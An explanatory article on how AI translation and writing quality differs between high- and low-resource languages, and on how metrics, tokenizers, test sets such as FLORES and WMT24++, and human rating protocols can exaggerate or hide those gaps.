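# Gaps in AI text quality between high-resource and low-resource languages, and how evaluation shows or hides them

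## What a language gap is and why a score can misstate it

AI systems that translate, summarise or answer questions write better in some languages than in others. A language gap is the difference in quality between one system's text in two languages on comparable tasks, such as translating the same hundred news reports from English into French and into Yoruba. Developers publish scores as an indirect measure of quality, and a second program usually computes them. That program may also work better in French than in Yoruba, so a difference in published scores can come from the writing, the scoring, or both.

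### High-resource and low-resource languages

Researchers sort languages by how much material exists for building language software. A high-resource language, such as English or Japanese, has a lot of digital text and many labelled datasets, in which people have marked the right answer, the correct translation or the quality of a text. A low-resource language has little digital text and few labelled datasets or evaluation tools, even if many people speak it.

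The classification that most later work starts from is that of Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They placed nearly 2,500 languages on two axes. For labelled data they counted the datasets in two large catalogues, and for unlabelled text they counted Wikipedia pages. A dataset counted as one unit whatever its size, because a competitive translation system needs millions of examples and a question-answering system perhaps a hundred thousand. Six classes came out of this:

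| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | The Winners | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

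The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to its digital resources. Dutch had 29 million speakers, 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 catalogued datasets, while Somali had 18 million speakers, 5,500 articles and 2 datasets. Joshi and colleagues' conference slides (2020) show how this affected users at the time. A translation system translated "The tiger moved across the grass" correctly into Dutch, but its Somali output meant that beans moved on grass. The imbalance has lasted. English still accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), and some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers have a far smaller share of the web than of the world's speakers.

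The classes remain in use. *MLAIRE* (2026), a protocol for testing multilingual search, treats classes 0 to 2 as low-resource, class 3 as mid-resource and classes 4 and 5 as high-resource. But the counts behind them are more than six years old, and Wikipedia was always a doubtful measure. The thesis *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) points out that the size of a language's Wikipedia is often a poor guide to how much text exists in that language, and proposes counting text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, instead. *BYOL* (2026) counts words in a cleaned web corpus. It classes languages with fewer than 5 million words as extremely low-resource, those with up to 2 billion as low-resource and those with more than 100 billion as high-resource. Translation researchers count sentence pairs. In *Omnilingual MT*, which describes Meta's translation system for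 1,600 languages, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) call the usual definition "somewhat arbitrary". They keep the older threshold of one million pairs as the top of the low-resource range, but add a high-resource class above 50 million and two classes below 40,000.

A language can change class when another researcher counts something else. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a close reading of 150 papers that use the term, found no agreed meaning. A shortage of labelled data was the most common criterion but made up only about 40% of the criteria; others included missing software, few speakers, few linguists, poverty and political neglect. Languages in the same class also differ in ways that affect evaluation. Cherokee and Kalaallisut (Greenlandic) are both in class 1, but Cherokee has about 2,000 speakers, while Kalaallisut has about 50,000 and is an official language,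 which presumably makes it easier to find people who can rate a text. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) argues that "low-resourced" should name a state that a language can leave, and gives Arabic as one that has left it. Anyone who reports a language gap should say which count they used to classify each language and what year it comes from.

### Why the quality differs

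The most obvious cause of a language gap is the amount of training text. A language model sees far more English than Somali. Alastruey and colleagues plotted their system's translation quality in 1,560 languages against the number of sentence pairs available for each. Quality rose with data, with a visible step near 40,000 pairs (roughly a Bible plus one other source) and another near a million. Some languages with fewer than 1,000 pairs still did well, probably because they closely resemble a high-resource language and the model could apply what it had learned from that language. A few with more than a million did badly, and the researchers suspected poor data, a narrow range of subjects, or a script that the system handles poorly. Quality in the plot was itself a metric score, so the plot is more reliable for the overall trend than for the quality of any one language.

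The second cause is the quality of the text. Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) names two limits for languages such as Swahili and Burmese: scarce data, both labelled and unlabelled, and data that poorly represents the language and the society that uses it. For many smaller languages, the largest body of translated text is scripture. Alastruey and colleagues trained on it because they had nothing broader, but warned that a model trained to write from the Bible will use an old and formal style. Software that sorts web pages by language also sometimes mislabels them, especially when a dialect shares a script with a larger standard language.

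Developers then tune a model on sample answers and on people's judgements of its answers. That work needs labelled data and paid native speakers, which low-resource languages lack by definition. The shortage seems likely to affect tone and helpfulness more than grammar, though the sources that describe it do not isolate its effect.

### Tokenizers and what they cost

The remaining cause is the tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens, or pieces from a fixed vocabulary, before a model reads it. Developers build that vocabulary from a sample of text in which English usually dominates. Strings that occur often in the sample become single tokens, while the tokenizer splits rare strings into short fragments, sometimes single letters or bytes.

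In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) counted the tokens in 2,009 sentences professionally translated into the languages of India. With the tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and kept for GPT-5, the average sentence takes 26 tokens in English and about 131 in Odia, a language with its own script. Dividing a language's total by the English total gives a ratio, P. Providers charge per token, so the same content costs P times as much as in English. A model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, is also limited in tokens, so it holds only 1/P as much content.

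| Language | Tokens per average sentence | Price relative to English | Content that fits in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Hindi | 41 | 1.57 | 64% |
| Odia | 131 | 5.01 | 20% |
| Santali (Ol Chiki script) | 358 | 13.72 | 7% |

Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a customer-service bot handling 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o would cost 56,640 rupees in English and 283,601 in Odia. They assumed the length of the chats but measured the ratio between the two languages. Odia replies also take longer, because they use more tokens and a model produces tokens one at a time.

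Much of this depends on how the tokenizer is designed. The ratio for Hindi was 4.78 on the earlier GPT-4's tokenizer, and *GlotScript* (2023) found that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights took 1,983 tokens in English and 20,071 in Sinhala. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* shows one greeting in Gujarati falling from 145 tokens to 33 with the newer vocabulary. Santali's ratio rose slightly with the same change, but a tokenizer from the Indian company Sarvam AI brings it down to 1.81, and Odia's to 1.43. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that the same Khmer text can cost about six times as much under one provider's tokenizer as under another's. Script explains only part of the difference. In a set of programming lessons, *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found a higher ratio for Yoruba (2.37), which uses Latin letters with tone marks and underdots,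 than for Bengali (1.56), which has its own script. Even French needs 31% to 58% more tokens than English, according to *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026).

Published ratios can be hard to compare because they are calculated differently. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) gives Yoruba a ratio of 1.85 and Zulu 2.26, while *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026), using the same OpenAI tokenizer, gives Yoruba 3.14 and Zulu 1.62. The two papers use different texts, and they also count differently. Câmara compares total tokens for the same document, while Somide compares tokens per word. Zulu puts into one long word what other languages spread over several short ones, so counting per word raises its ratio. The total is the right figure for estimating price and how much text fits in a model's context window. Several of these authors also develop tokenizers or models, which is a reason to check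 their conclusions, but the tokenizers used for these counts are public, so anyone can recount the tokens.

There is less agreement on how much an inefficient tokenizer also worsens the writing. Arimbur and colleagues cite one study in which tokenizer quality strongly affected multilingual models and another in which using fewer tokens did not by itself improve the model. Token ratios, though good evidence about cost, are therefore weak evidence about quality.

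### Understanding, writing and the parts of quality

A system can understand a language that it cannot write. Translating out of a language tests understanding, while translating into it tests writing. Alastruey and colleagues ran both tests with the Bible. They estimate that one of their models conveyed the core meaning of most sentences when translating into English from 440 languages, compared with 221 for the older system NLLB-200. In the other direction, the output of every outside model they tried fell to a near-random level after the best 300 to 400 target languages. Their own models stayed above that level for about 1,200, but this is a low standard, and they acknowledge that no automatic score they had could judge whether the text in the rarer languages was grammatical or natural. A test in which a model reads Yoruba and answers in English, or picks a multiple-choice option, therefore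 gives little information about how well it would write Yoruba.

Written quality has several parts, and a text can fail in one while it does well in the others.

- Accuracy is faithfulness to the source or to the facts. In one of Alastruey and colleagues' examples, a Swedish sentence about a cucumber became an English sentence about a tomato, in perfectly good English.
- Fluency is whether the text reads as a competent native writer would have put it, with the right grammar and the right degree of formality.
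- The right language or variety is a separate requirement. Systems that should write Egyptian Arabic often produce Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. Output wholly or partly in a language or variety that the user did not request is wrong-language output.
- Cultural fit covers examples, forms of address, units and assumptions that suit the reader. One system turned a five-euro coffee into a five-dollar coffee for no reason that the text supplied.

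A single score has to fold all of these into one number. Two languages with the same score may have quite different faults.

### How a score goes wrong

Human ratings come closest to measuring quality directly. People who know the language read the output and mark its errors, score it, or both. These ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and for some languages qualified raters are hard to find. Most published comparisons therefore use a metric, which is an automatic procedure for scoring the quality of generated text. Some metrics count the words or letter sequences that the output shares with a reference, a text that a human wrote for the same task. Others are neural models trained on past human ratings to predict new ones. Still others are large language models instructed to grade the text.

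Researchers usually justify a metric by its correlation with human ratings. A rank correlation of 1 means the metric puts a set of texts in the same order as the raters do, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. In Alastruey and colleagues' tests, the best metric reached 0.62 for translation between high-resource languages and 0.49 where both languages had fewer resources, so metrics are noisier where data is scarce. For comparing languages, errors that go in the same direction on every text in a language are a bigger problem than this noise, because random errors tend to cancel over many texts and consistent ones do not.

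Suppose that quality runs from 0 to 100, and write q for the true average quality of a system's texts in some language, s for the average score a metric gives them, and b for the metric's average error in that language. Then

s = q + b.

Write H for a high-resource language and L for a low-resource one. Subtracting the score in L from the score in H gives the measured gap:

s_H − s_L = (q_H − q_L) + (b_H − b_L).

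The first bracket is the language gap. The second is cross-lingual scoring bias, the metric's tendency to give different scores to texts of equal quality in different languages. Two invented cases show how much this bias can distort the measured gap. In both, the true quality is 80 in H and 60 in L, so the true gap is 20 points, and the metric scores H correctly.

| Case | q_H | q_L | b_H | b_L | s_H | s_L | Measured gap |
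|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient in L | 80 | 60 | 0 | +15 | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| Harsh in L | 80 | 60 | 0 | −15 | 80 | 45 | 35 |

Both scores are for the same texts, but a reader who saw only the first would conclude that the system serves both languages about equally, and a reader who saw only the second would conclude that it hardly works in L.

In practice, a metric could be too lenient or too harsh. It is lenient when it misses faults that a native reader would catch. Alastruey and colleagues found that human raters marked down translations written in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, but none of the automatic metrics they tried reflected this penalty. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns that model-based graders often overestimate performance in low-resource languages. A metric is harsh when it marks down good text. For example,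 where a language has no standard spelling, a correct translation may share few letter sequences with the one reference it is compared with.

The makers of metrics know about the problem. Alastruey and colleagues noticed that a few translations into Chinese, Spanish and French scored higher than translations of the same source languages into English. They could not tell whether the systems had more training data for those pairs or the metrics were less strict outside English, so they could not separate the score s into q and b. They add that such metrics "are generally not intended for comparisons between different target languages".

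A metric's correlation with human ratings within a language does not show how much of a score gap comes from text quality and how much from the metric. If a metric adds 15 points to every text in one language, the order of those texts does not change, and neither does the correlation. A metric could therefore correlate perfectly with human ratings within each of two languages and still misstate the gap between them by any amount. Human ratings on a scale that means the same thing in both languages would help, but they are hard to get when the two groups of raters do not read each other's language.

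The formula simplifies by treating b as one number per language. When b is constant, comparisons within a language are safe. For example, if an update raises true quality in L from 60 to 70, the lenient metric rises from 75 to 85 and correctly shows a ten-point improvement. But b can also change with the system. If the update makes the model drift into a neighbouring major language that the metric scores as equivalent to L, the score might hold steady or even rise while the text becomes less useful to the people who asked for L.

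## Choosing the languages and the test texts

Even an unbiased metric can misstate a language gap, because the quality q in the formula above is an average over the languages and texts an evaluator chooses, and either choice can hide a gap.

### Which languages

A benchmark can cover dozens of languages and still include very few low-resource ones. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual competition for translation systems, which had about 30 language pairs in 2025. The organisers single out English to Bhojpuri and English to Maasai as the lowest in resources, and Maasai was the only language of sub-Saharan Africa. If a system scored 30 points lower on both of these pairs, its average over 30 pairs would fall by only two points.

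Some evaluations leave out a whole region. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) presents a translation model from the company Cohere that supports 50 languages. The list includes Maltese, Irish and Icelandic but no language of sub-Saharan Africa, and the regional averages cover only Europe and a combined Middle East and Asia group. An average labelled "all languages" therefore gives no information about Hausa or Zulu.

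*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) surveyed 2,024 studies from 2021 to 2024. English was the most represented language even though the survey left out English-only benchmarks, and low-resource languages were under-represented. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025), which tracks language model scores, starts from the 100 most spoken languages. That rule includes large languages with little digital text but excludes small languages such as Kalaallisut.

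Language models may also perform better in the low-resource languages included in benchmarks than in other low-resource languages. In *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025) extended existing tests to 198 languages and concluded that the usual selections of languages tend to overestimate how well language models perform in low-resource languages. A likely reason is that a language gets a test set when it has an active research community, which also produces training data.

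### FLORES and what translation does to a test

Evaluators usually hold content constant with a parallel test set, which contains the same passages in every language. FLORES is the most widely used. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (Goyal, Gao and colleagues, 2021) presents 3,001 sentences from English Wikipedia and its sister sites, professionally translated into 101 languages. FLORES-200 extended the set to 200 languages in 2022, and contributors now correct and enlarge it as FLORES+. Since every language has the same sentences, an evaluator can test translation between any pair, such as Hausa into Northern Sotho, without going through English.

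Every version of FLORES except the English one is a translation. Translators tend to carry over the structure and word choices of the source, which produces a style known as translationese. When FLORES is used to test translation from Hausa into English, the system therefore gets Hausa text that was translated from English, which is probably easier to translate than what Hausa speakers write for each other. For this reason, WMT25 used only texts originally written in the source language for its own tests.

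The translations also contain mistakes. The FLORES teams had reviewers check translations for grammar, spelling and meaning, and accepted a language at a score of 90 out of 100. In FLORES-101 the reviewers saw a 20% sample. Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, asked native speakers to go through the public sentences, which come in one part for developing systems and another for testing them. The reviewers corrected this many:

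| Language | Development part (997 sentences) | Test part (1,012 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 632 (63.4%) | 70 (6.9%) |
| isiZulu | 190 (19.1%) | 226 (22.3%) |
| Northern Sotho | 67 (6.7%) | 62 (6.1%) |
| Xitsonga | no figure | 83 (8.2%) |

The Hausa text translated the name of the organisation Planned Parenthood literally, as a phrase about planned parents. Some odd word choices matched Google Translate's output, and the reviewers suspected that a machine had produced part of the text. The difference between the two Hausa figures is strange. Corrected sentences needed about 40 edits per 100 words in the test part, against 19 in the development part, so the reviewers may have corrected only the worst sentences in the test part. If so, 6.9% underestimates the faults.

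Abdulmumin and colleagues also list problems that users had reported. The files for four Arabic dialects, including Moroccan, were nearly identical to Standard Arabic, and the Cantonese file contained Mandarin in traditional characters. With references like these, a system that writes Standard Arabic when asked for Moroccan Arabic can get a high score.

Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) made a similar check in four languages in *Languages Still Left Behind*. One native speaker per language judged the first 50 sentences of the FLORES+ development set. An error counted as critical if it made the sentence incomprehensible or lost its main point.

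| Language | Correct sentences (of 50) | Critical errors | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76 |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70 |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64 |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40 |

Each sentence earns three points if it is correct, two if it has a minor error, one if it has a major error and none if it has a critical error. The quality score is the total as a percentage of the maximum. It is only roughly comparable with the 90 that FLORES required, because the FLORES-101 paper did not explain how it calculated its score. A second formula, which divides the errors by the number of words, gave Asante Twi 94 and the other three languages between 71 and 86. Each language had only one rater, so nobody can tell how strict each rater was. Strictness could explain many of the minor errors, but it hardly explains the worst Jinghpaw sentences. In one, police asking protesters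 to move back onto the pavement became people giving instructions about houses that blocked the way.

Some of the problems came from English sentences that partly test whether a translator knows the subject. Jinghpaw speakers in northern Myanmar have no native word for spring, because their climate does not have four seasons, and no accepted term for a pit stop in motor racing. The Japanese rater did not know what a co-driver was in that sport.

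### How a faulty test changes the score

Taguchi and colleagues then measured how this affects a system's evaluation. They further trained a small version of NLLB-200 on Jinghpaw stories and dictionary examples, and scored its translations from English into Jinghpaw with BLEU, a metric from 0 to 100 based on the word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

| Test texts | Original model | After training on Jinghpaw texts |
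|---|---|---|
| FLORES+ | 9.68 | 2.50 |
| Stories | 3.67 | 11.40 |
| Dialogues | 13.05 | 21.75 |

Anyone who looked only at FLORES+ would have concluded that the training ruined the model. The improvement on stories is unsurprising because the test and training stories came from the same collection. The dialogues are better evidence because they came from a source the model had not trained on, but there were only 222 of them. The FLORES+ score probably fell both because the model had moved away from news and travel writing and because most of the references may already have been wrong. The experiment cannot separate these two causes.

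A second experiment in the same paper gives weaker evidence. Taguchi and colleagues built fake translations from the names in each English sentence, followed by the word "dummy" fifty times, and these had an average BLEU of 0.29. They call this score non-trivial, but it is very small compared with their real systems' scores of about 2 to 25. The padding also makes it hard to say how much copied names would add to the score of an actual translation.

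Bad reference translations can widen or narrow the measured gap. A good translation that differs from a wrong reference loses points, which exaggerates the gap. A machine-translated reference raises the scores of systems that make the same choices as that machine, which can hide the gap. Correcting references helps, but it also means that two scores on "FLORES" may rest on different references. *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task of the Open Language Data Initiative* (Dale, Burchell and colleagues, 2025) reports that the task accepted eight contributions in one year, seven of which extended or revised existing datasets. Evaluators should therefore state which version of a dataset they used.

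### BOUQuET and WMT24++

Andrews, Artetxe and Coria Meglioli (2025) built *BOUQuET* to avoid starting from English. Its writers composed new paragraphs in non-English languages, chosen from the 23 languages that half of the world's people commonly use, and covered a range of subjects and levels of formality. A translator who reads one of those languages well but has little English can work directly from it. The team kept the texts manageable for non-expert translators so that volunteers could add languages. By 2026, Alastruey and colleagues counted 275 languages and had collected human ratings of translations for a companion set, Met-BOUQuET.

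This design deals with the English bias better than FLORES does, and paragraphs let an evaluator see whether a system keeps its pronouns and forms of address consistent. But nearly all of the 275 versions are translations. Writers also composed the texts for a test and kept them fairly simple, so they may be easier to translate than the letters and forms people need translated.

WMT24++ keeps the English source texts of the 2024 WMT competition, which cover several subject areas, and adds human translations into 55 languages and dialects. The 171 documents are divided into 998 segments, most of them paragraphs. Evaluators can test writing in all of those languages on the same material, and the English is authentic. But English speakers wrote the texts, so the topics are foreign, as they are in FLORES.

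### Prompts for open-ended writing

Open-ended tasks have no source text, so the evaluator needs prompts and has to decide where to get them. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, by Kocmi, Agrawal and colleagues, covers five types of problem in 30 languages, including open-ended writing.

The cheap option is to write the prompts in English and translate them. Every language then gets the same request, which makes scores look comparable, but translation causes problems similar to those in FLORES. A request for a poem about spring is ordinary in English, but Jinghpaw has no native word for spring, so the model must first deal with the concept. A mistranslated prompt does more damage than a mistranslated sentence in a translation test, because the model may answer the wrong question well and the rater will still mark it down. Translated prompts can also hide a gap, because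 they cover what English speakers ask for. A model that knows those subjects from its English training may do well on them in Yoruba and still fail when a Yoruba speaker asks about a local school form.

Prompts that speakers write themselves avoid both problems, but then the content differs between languages. If French speakers write essay questions and Yoruba speakers write short practical ones, it is unclear whether a difference in scores comes from the language or the prompts. The best compromise is probably to give each group the same brief, specifying how many letters and explanations to ask for and at what length, let speakers choose the subjects, and translate a portion of each group's prompts into the other language. Comparing the two portions would show how much a prompt's origin matters. This costs more than translation alone because it needs paid speakers at every step.

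### Machine-translated test sets

When a language has no test, researchers often machine-translate an English one. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* uses human translations where it can and Google's translation system for the remaining languages, because that system beat every general-purpose language model in the monitor's own FLORES+ test. But machine translation is likely to be worst in the languages that lack a test, so a low score there could reflect a bad translation or a weak model.

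*XTREME* (2020), a benchmark for 40 languages, compared machine-translated tests with professional translations of the same questions. The machine-translated version underestimated a model's score by 3.0 points on question answering, and overestimated its accuracy by 2.4 points on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Both errors are small but go in opposite directions, so an evaluator cannot correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount. The comparison was also possible only in languages that already had a professional translation, and today's systems are much stronger than those of 2020.

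Rajaee and colleagues covered four tasks in their 198-language study. They found that the translation errors that matter vary from task to task, so the machine-translated tests were reliable in some conditions and misleading in others. They conclude that the method is not yet fully reliable but is too useful to ignore for tracking progress. The task plausibly matters because a clumsily translated football report is still recognisably about football, so it can still be used to test topic labelling, while a question that depends on one word may become unanswerable.

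None of this supports judging writing against machine-translated references, because a system could score well by repeating the translator's mistakes.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a system's training data includes the test. The system may then reproduce memorised text, which raises its score without improving what users get. FLORES has been public since 2021. Contamination could exaggerate the gap between French and Yoruba if the training data includes only the French version, or conceal it if the test set is among the few clean Yoruba texts on the web.

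The main defence against testing a model on texts it was trained on is to use recent material. For WMT25, the organisers took news from February 2025, social media posts from March and April, and an English story that appeared in April. The Japanese stories were an exception. They date from 1938 and 1942, although a digital library had recently put them online. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues tested Cohere's model on the WMT 2026 texts because the texts came out after they had finished building the model.

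Another defence against contamination is to test on material that web crawlers cannot reach. For *OpenWHO*, Merx, Suominen and colleagues (2025) collected 2,978 professionally translated documents from the World Health Organization's online courses, in more than 20 languages, nine of them low-resource. For those nine, it is one of the few tests on a subject where a bad translation could hurt someone. These precautions do not show how much contamination had raised earlier scores.

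### Ceilings and difficulty sampling

An easy test makes the gap between a system's strong and weak languages look small. In an invented example, a system scores 97 in French and 91 in Yoruba on short, simple sentences. The French score has almost no room to rise, and the gap is only 6 points. On long opinion articles, the same system might score 90 in French and 62 in Yoruba, a gap of 28 points.

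Tests have been getting too easy for the best systems. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (Proietti, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) looks at human ratings from WMT24, in which raters marked errors and scored each passage from 0 to 100. The best system in each language almost always got 90 or more, and in Spanish the top systems made hardly any errors.

Their remedy is to select harder texts. They count a text as harder when its translation receives a lower quality score, and they trained a model to predict that score from the source text alone. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.18 with the human scores, compared with 0.12 for text length alone and 0.08 for a prompted GPT-4o. Even a perfect predictor would reach only 0.22 if it gave each text a single difficulty score for all systems and target languages.

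WMT25 used an improved version of this model to score every paragraph, then averaged the scores for each document. The organisers discarded garbled documents by hand and kept the hardest of the rest. They did this only for news, speech and social media because they had too little material in the other categories.

Difficulty sampling has weaknesses for measuring a language gap. It favours long texts, and it gives each text the same difficulty score for every target language. A perfect predictor that could score each language separately would reach 0.30 instead of 0.22, so difficulty depends on the target language. The ratings behind the model come mostly from well-resourced languages, and a text that is hard to translate into Czech may not be hard to translate into Maasai. Hard texts can also push a weak language to the bottom of the scale. At WMT25 even the best system into Maasai averaged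 11.5 out of 100, which leaves little room to distinguish poor systems from useless ones.

By 2026 Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues considered WMT24++ mostly "solved" for the top systems. They had human raters mark errors in one strong system's translations of the WMT24 texts and the newer WMT26 texts. The share of segments with at least one major error was 15.8% on the older texts and 24.0% on the newer ones. It rose from 14.2% to 34.9% in Mexican Spanish but fell from 29.9% to 19.3% in Korean, so the newer test is not harder in every language. The two rounds also used somewhat different raters and rating scales. All nine languages compared were high-resource, so the "solved" judgement applies to those. WMT24++ may still be difficult for the top systems in a low-resource language. Comparing that language with French would then understate the gap, because the French score is near its ceiling.

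### When there is no test set in the language

An evaluator in this position can work down the following list and stop at the first step that is affordable.

1. Look for the language in the current versions of FLORES+, BOUQuET, WMT24++ and OpenWHO, since coverage changes every year. Before using what turns up, pay a native speaker to check 50 sentences and confirm the dialect and script. If many are wrong, have them corrected or go to step 2.
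2. Collect one or two hundred recent passages of the kind that users will submit, some of them originally written in the language itself, and pay translators to put them into the other language. For open-ended writing, have speakers write prompts to a common brief.
3. If there is money for a reviewer but not for translators, machine-translate an existing test, use it only for tasks with a fixed answer, and have the reviewer discard broken items. Report the result as a measure of understanding.
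4. If only scripture exists, use it to find out whether the system can produce the language at all, as Alastruey and colleagues did with the Bible. Draw no conclusion about everyday writing.

At any step, it helps to try a few passages in both languages first. If the high-resource language scores near the maximum, evaluators can add harder texts, and if the low-resource language scores near zero, they can add easier ones, keeping the same mixture in both languages.

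## Human ratings and the gap they show

Most large translation evaluations now use one of two protocols for human ratings. In both, raters mark the errors in a passage before it gets a score.

### From marked errors to a score

In Error Span Annotation (ESA), a rater sees the source text next to one translation, usually a paragraph at a time with the rest of the document in view. The rater highlights each error, labels it minor or major, and then scores the paragraph from 0 to 100. Kocmi and colleagues, who organised WMT25, expect this score to be steadier than one based on a general impression, because the rater has just looked closely at the errors.

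Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) starts with the same highlighting. The rater also assigns each error a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, but does not choose an overall score. Instead, a formula gives each error a penalty based on its severity and category, and adds the penalties up. The penalty is commonly five points for a major error and one for a minor error. A translation without errors scores 0, and all others score below 0.

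Suppose a clinic writes to a patient in French, "Ne mangez rien après minuit. La clinique ouvre à huit heures." A system translates this as "Do not eat anything after noon. The clinic opens at eight hours."

| | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| "noon" instead of "midnight" | major | major, mistranslation: −5 |
| "eight hours" instead of "eight o'clock" | minor | minor, fluency: −1 |
| Score | the rater's choice, perhaps 40 | −6 |

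A second ESA rater might mark the same two errors and give 65, reasoning that a patient who fasts from noon will be hungry but safe. MQM's formula removes this kind of disagreement, though two raters can still differ over whether an error is major. But it also deducts the same five points for a wrong hour in a medical instruction as in a short story.

WMT25 used MQM for English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, and ESA for its other 14 human-rated language pairs. MQM scores can't be converted to ESA scores because MQM penalties add up over a passage and have no lower limit. The best system into Korean scored −2.5, which can't be ranked above or below a score of 88.7 into Czech.

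### Who the raters are

A rater has to read the source language well, know the target language natively, and have hours to spare. Microsoft supplied WMT25 with about 40 raters each for Japanese and Chinese, all professional translators or linguists. For Icelandic, a national research institute provided five paid translators with 3 to 25 years of experience. Toloka, a company that recruits paid workers online, supplied the raters for six languages, including Bhojpuri and Maasai, which had four raters each. The Toloka raters were bilingual native speakers who had done well on the company's earlier tasks.

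Some researchers have no human raters. For WMT26, Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, built a program that checks translations for errors, including translations into Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks. They took 2,000 segments of existing translations, treated 1,000 as free of errors, and damaged the rest by adding and removing random words, changing punctuation and inserting bits of the source text. They acknowledge that this falls far short of a real set of rated translations. A program that does well on this test can spot a missing word, but it may not notice a wrong case ending or a sentence that no Sámi speaker would write.

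Even with enough money, an evaluator may have little choice of raters for a small language. The language may have few speakers who also read English at a professional level, and those few may write different dialects or use different spellings.

### The WMT25 scores

The WMT25 organisers used automatic scores to pick about 18 systems for each language pair. They had already selected the test texts partly for difficulty, and they kept the half on which the systems' translations differed most, so the scores reflect performance on hard texts. Each rating task took about an hour and covered one kind of text and the output of several systems. Every segment under ESA received two ratings, and each system received roughly 400. The organisers dropped the attention checks of earlier years, which they considered expensive and unreliable. Instead, all raters in a language did the same control task,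 which allowed the organisers to compare them.

The table covers the languages for which raters used ESA to score systems' translations from English. "Average of top scores" is the mean of the highest scores for each type of text, such as news or fiction. Agreement is the correlation between raters on the control task.

| Target language | Best system | Human translation | Average of top scores | Raters | Agreement |
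|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 92.6 | 94.5 | 4 | 0.85 |
| Serbian | 94.2 | 88.7 | 94.4 | 4 | 0.57 |
| Ukrainian | 90.3 | 87.3 | 90.9 | 2 | 0.64 |
| Czech | 88.7 | 84.5 | 90.1 | 1 | no figure |
| Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 | 90.5 | 39 | 0.23 |
| Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 | 91.4 | 40 | 0.28 |
| Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 | 84.8 | 6 | 0.36 |
| Italian | 79.4 | none | 82.1 | 7 | 0.51 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 | 84.9 | 8 | 0.53 |
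| Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 5 | 0.69 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 | 82.0 | 3 | 0.96 |
| Maasai | 9.8 | 9.6 | 11.5 | 4 | 0.17 |

The average of top scores evidently includes the human translations, although the organisers present it as the result of the best system in each language. In Icelandic, this average is 87.5, exactly the human translator's score, while no machine scored above 77.6 overall. The 11.5 for Maasai is the same kind of average, and the best single system in that language, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 9.8. The column for the best system is therefore the one to use for judging machines.

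Bhojpuri has the highest score in the table, 15 points above Italian, but the organisers warn readers not to conclude that machines translate better into Bhojpuri than into the other languages. Absolute scores are not directly comparable across languages because the systems, the raters and the sources differed. Bhojpuri is in class 1 of Joshi and colleagues' six classes. A good result is believable because Bhojpuri is close to Hindi, which has far more training text, but a better result than Japanese and Italian is harder to believe.

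The raters are probably the largest of these differences. Human raters, like metrics, have an average error in each language, which is the term b in the first section's formula, s = q + b. The Italian raters were employees of the AI company Cohere who grade the output of language models for a living, and they may well be harder to please than workers on a general platform. If one group gives 95 to any text it would send to a colleague, and another gives 80 to any text it would first polish a little, the 15-point difference comes from the raters' habits.

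### Why agreement does not settle it

High agreement between raters does not rule out that they were all generous, because a correlation does not depend on the level of the scores. The 0.85 for Bhojpuri means only that the four raters mostly gave their high and low scores to the same segments.

Low agreement does not have to mean careless work either. Raters find it easy to agree when the texts range from good to useless. In Egyptian Arabic, several systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead, and system averages ranged from 0.9 to 77.0. The three raters agreed almost perfectly, as people will when they all recognise the wrong variety. For Chinese, the rated systems all scored between 70.5 and 88.4. Differences in taste matter much more in a range that narrow, so the agreement of 0.23 is less alarming than it looks.

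Other signs suggest that some raters rushed. The two Ukrainian raters averaged 23 seconds per segment, though segments were about 100 words or longer. That is hardly enough time to read the English and the Ukrainian once, yet their agreement was a respectable 0.64. The organisers found that neither speed nor the number of marked errors predicted agreement.

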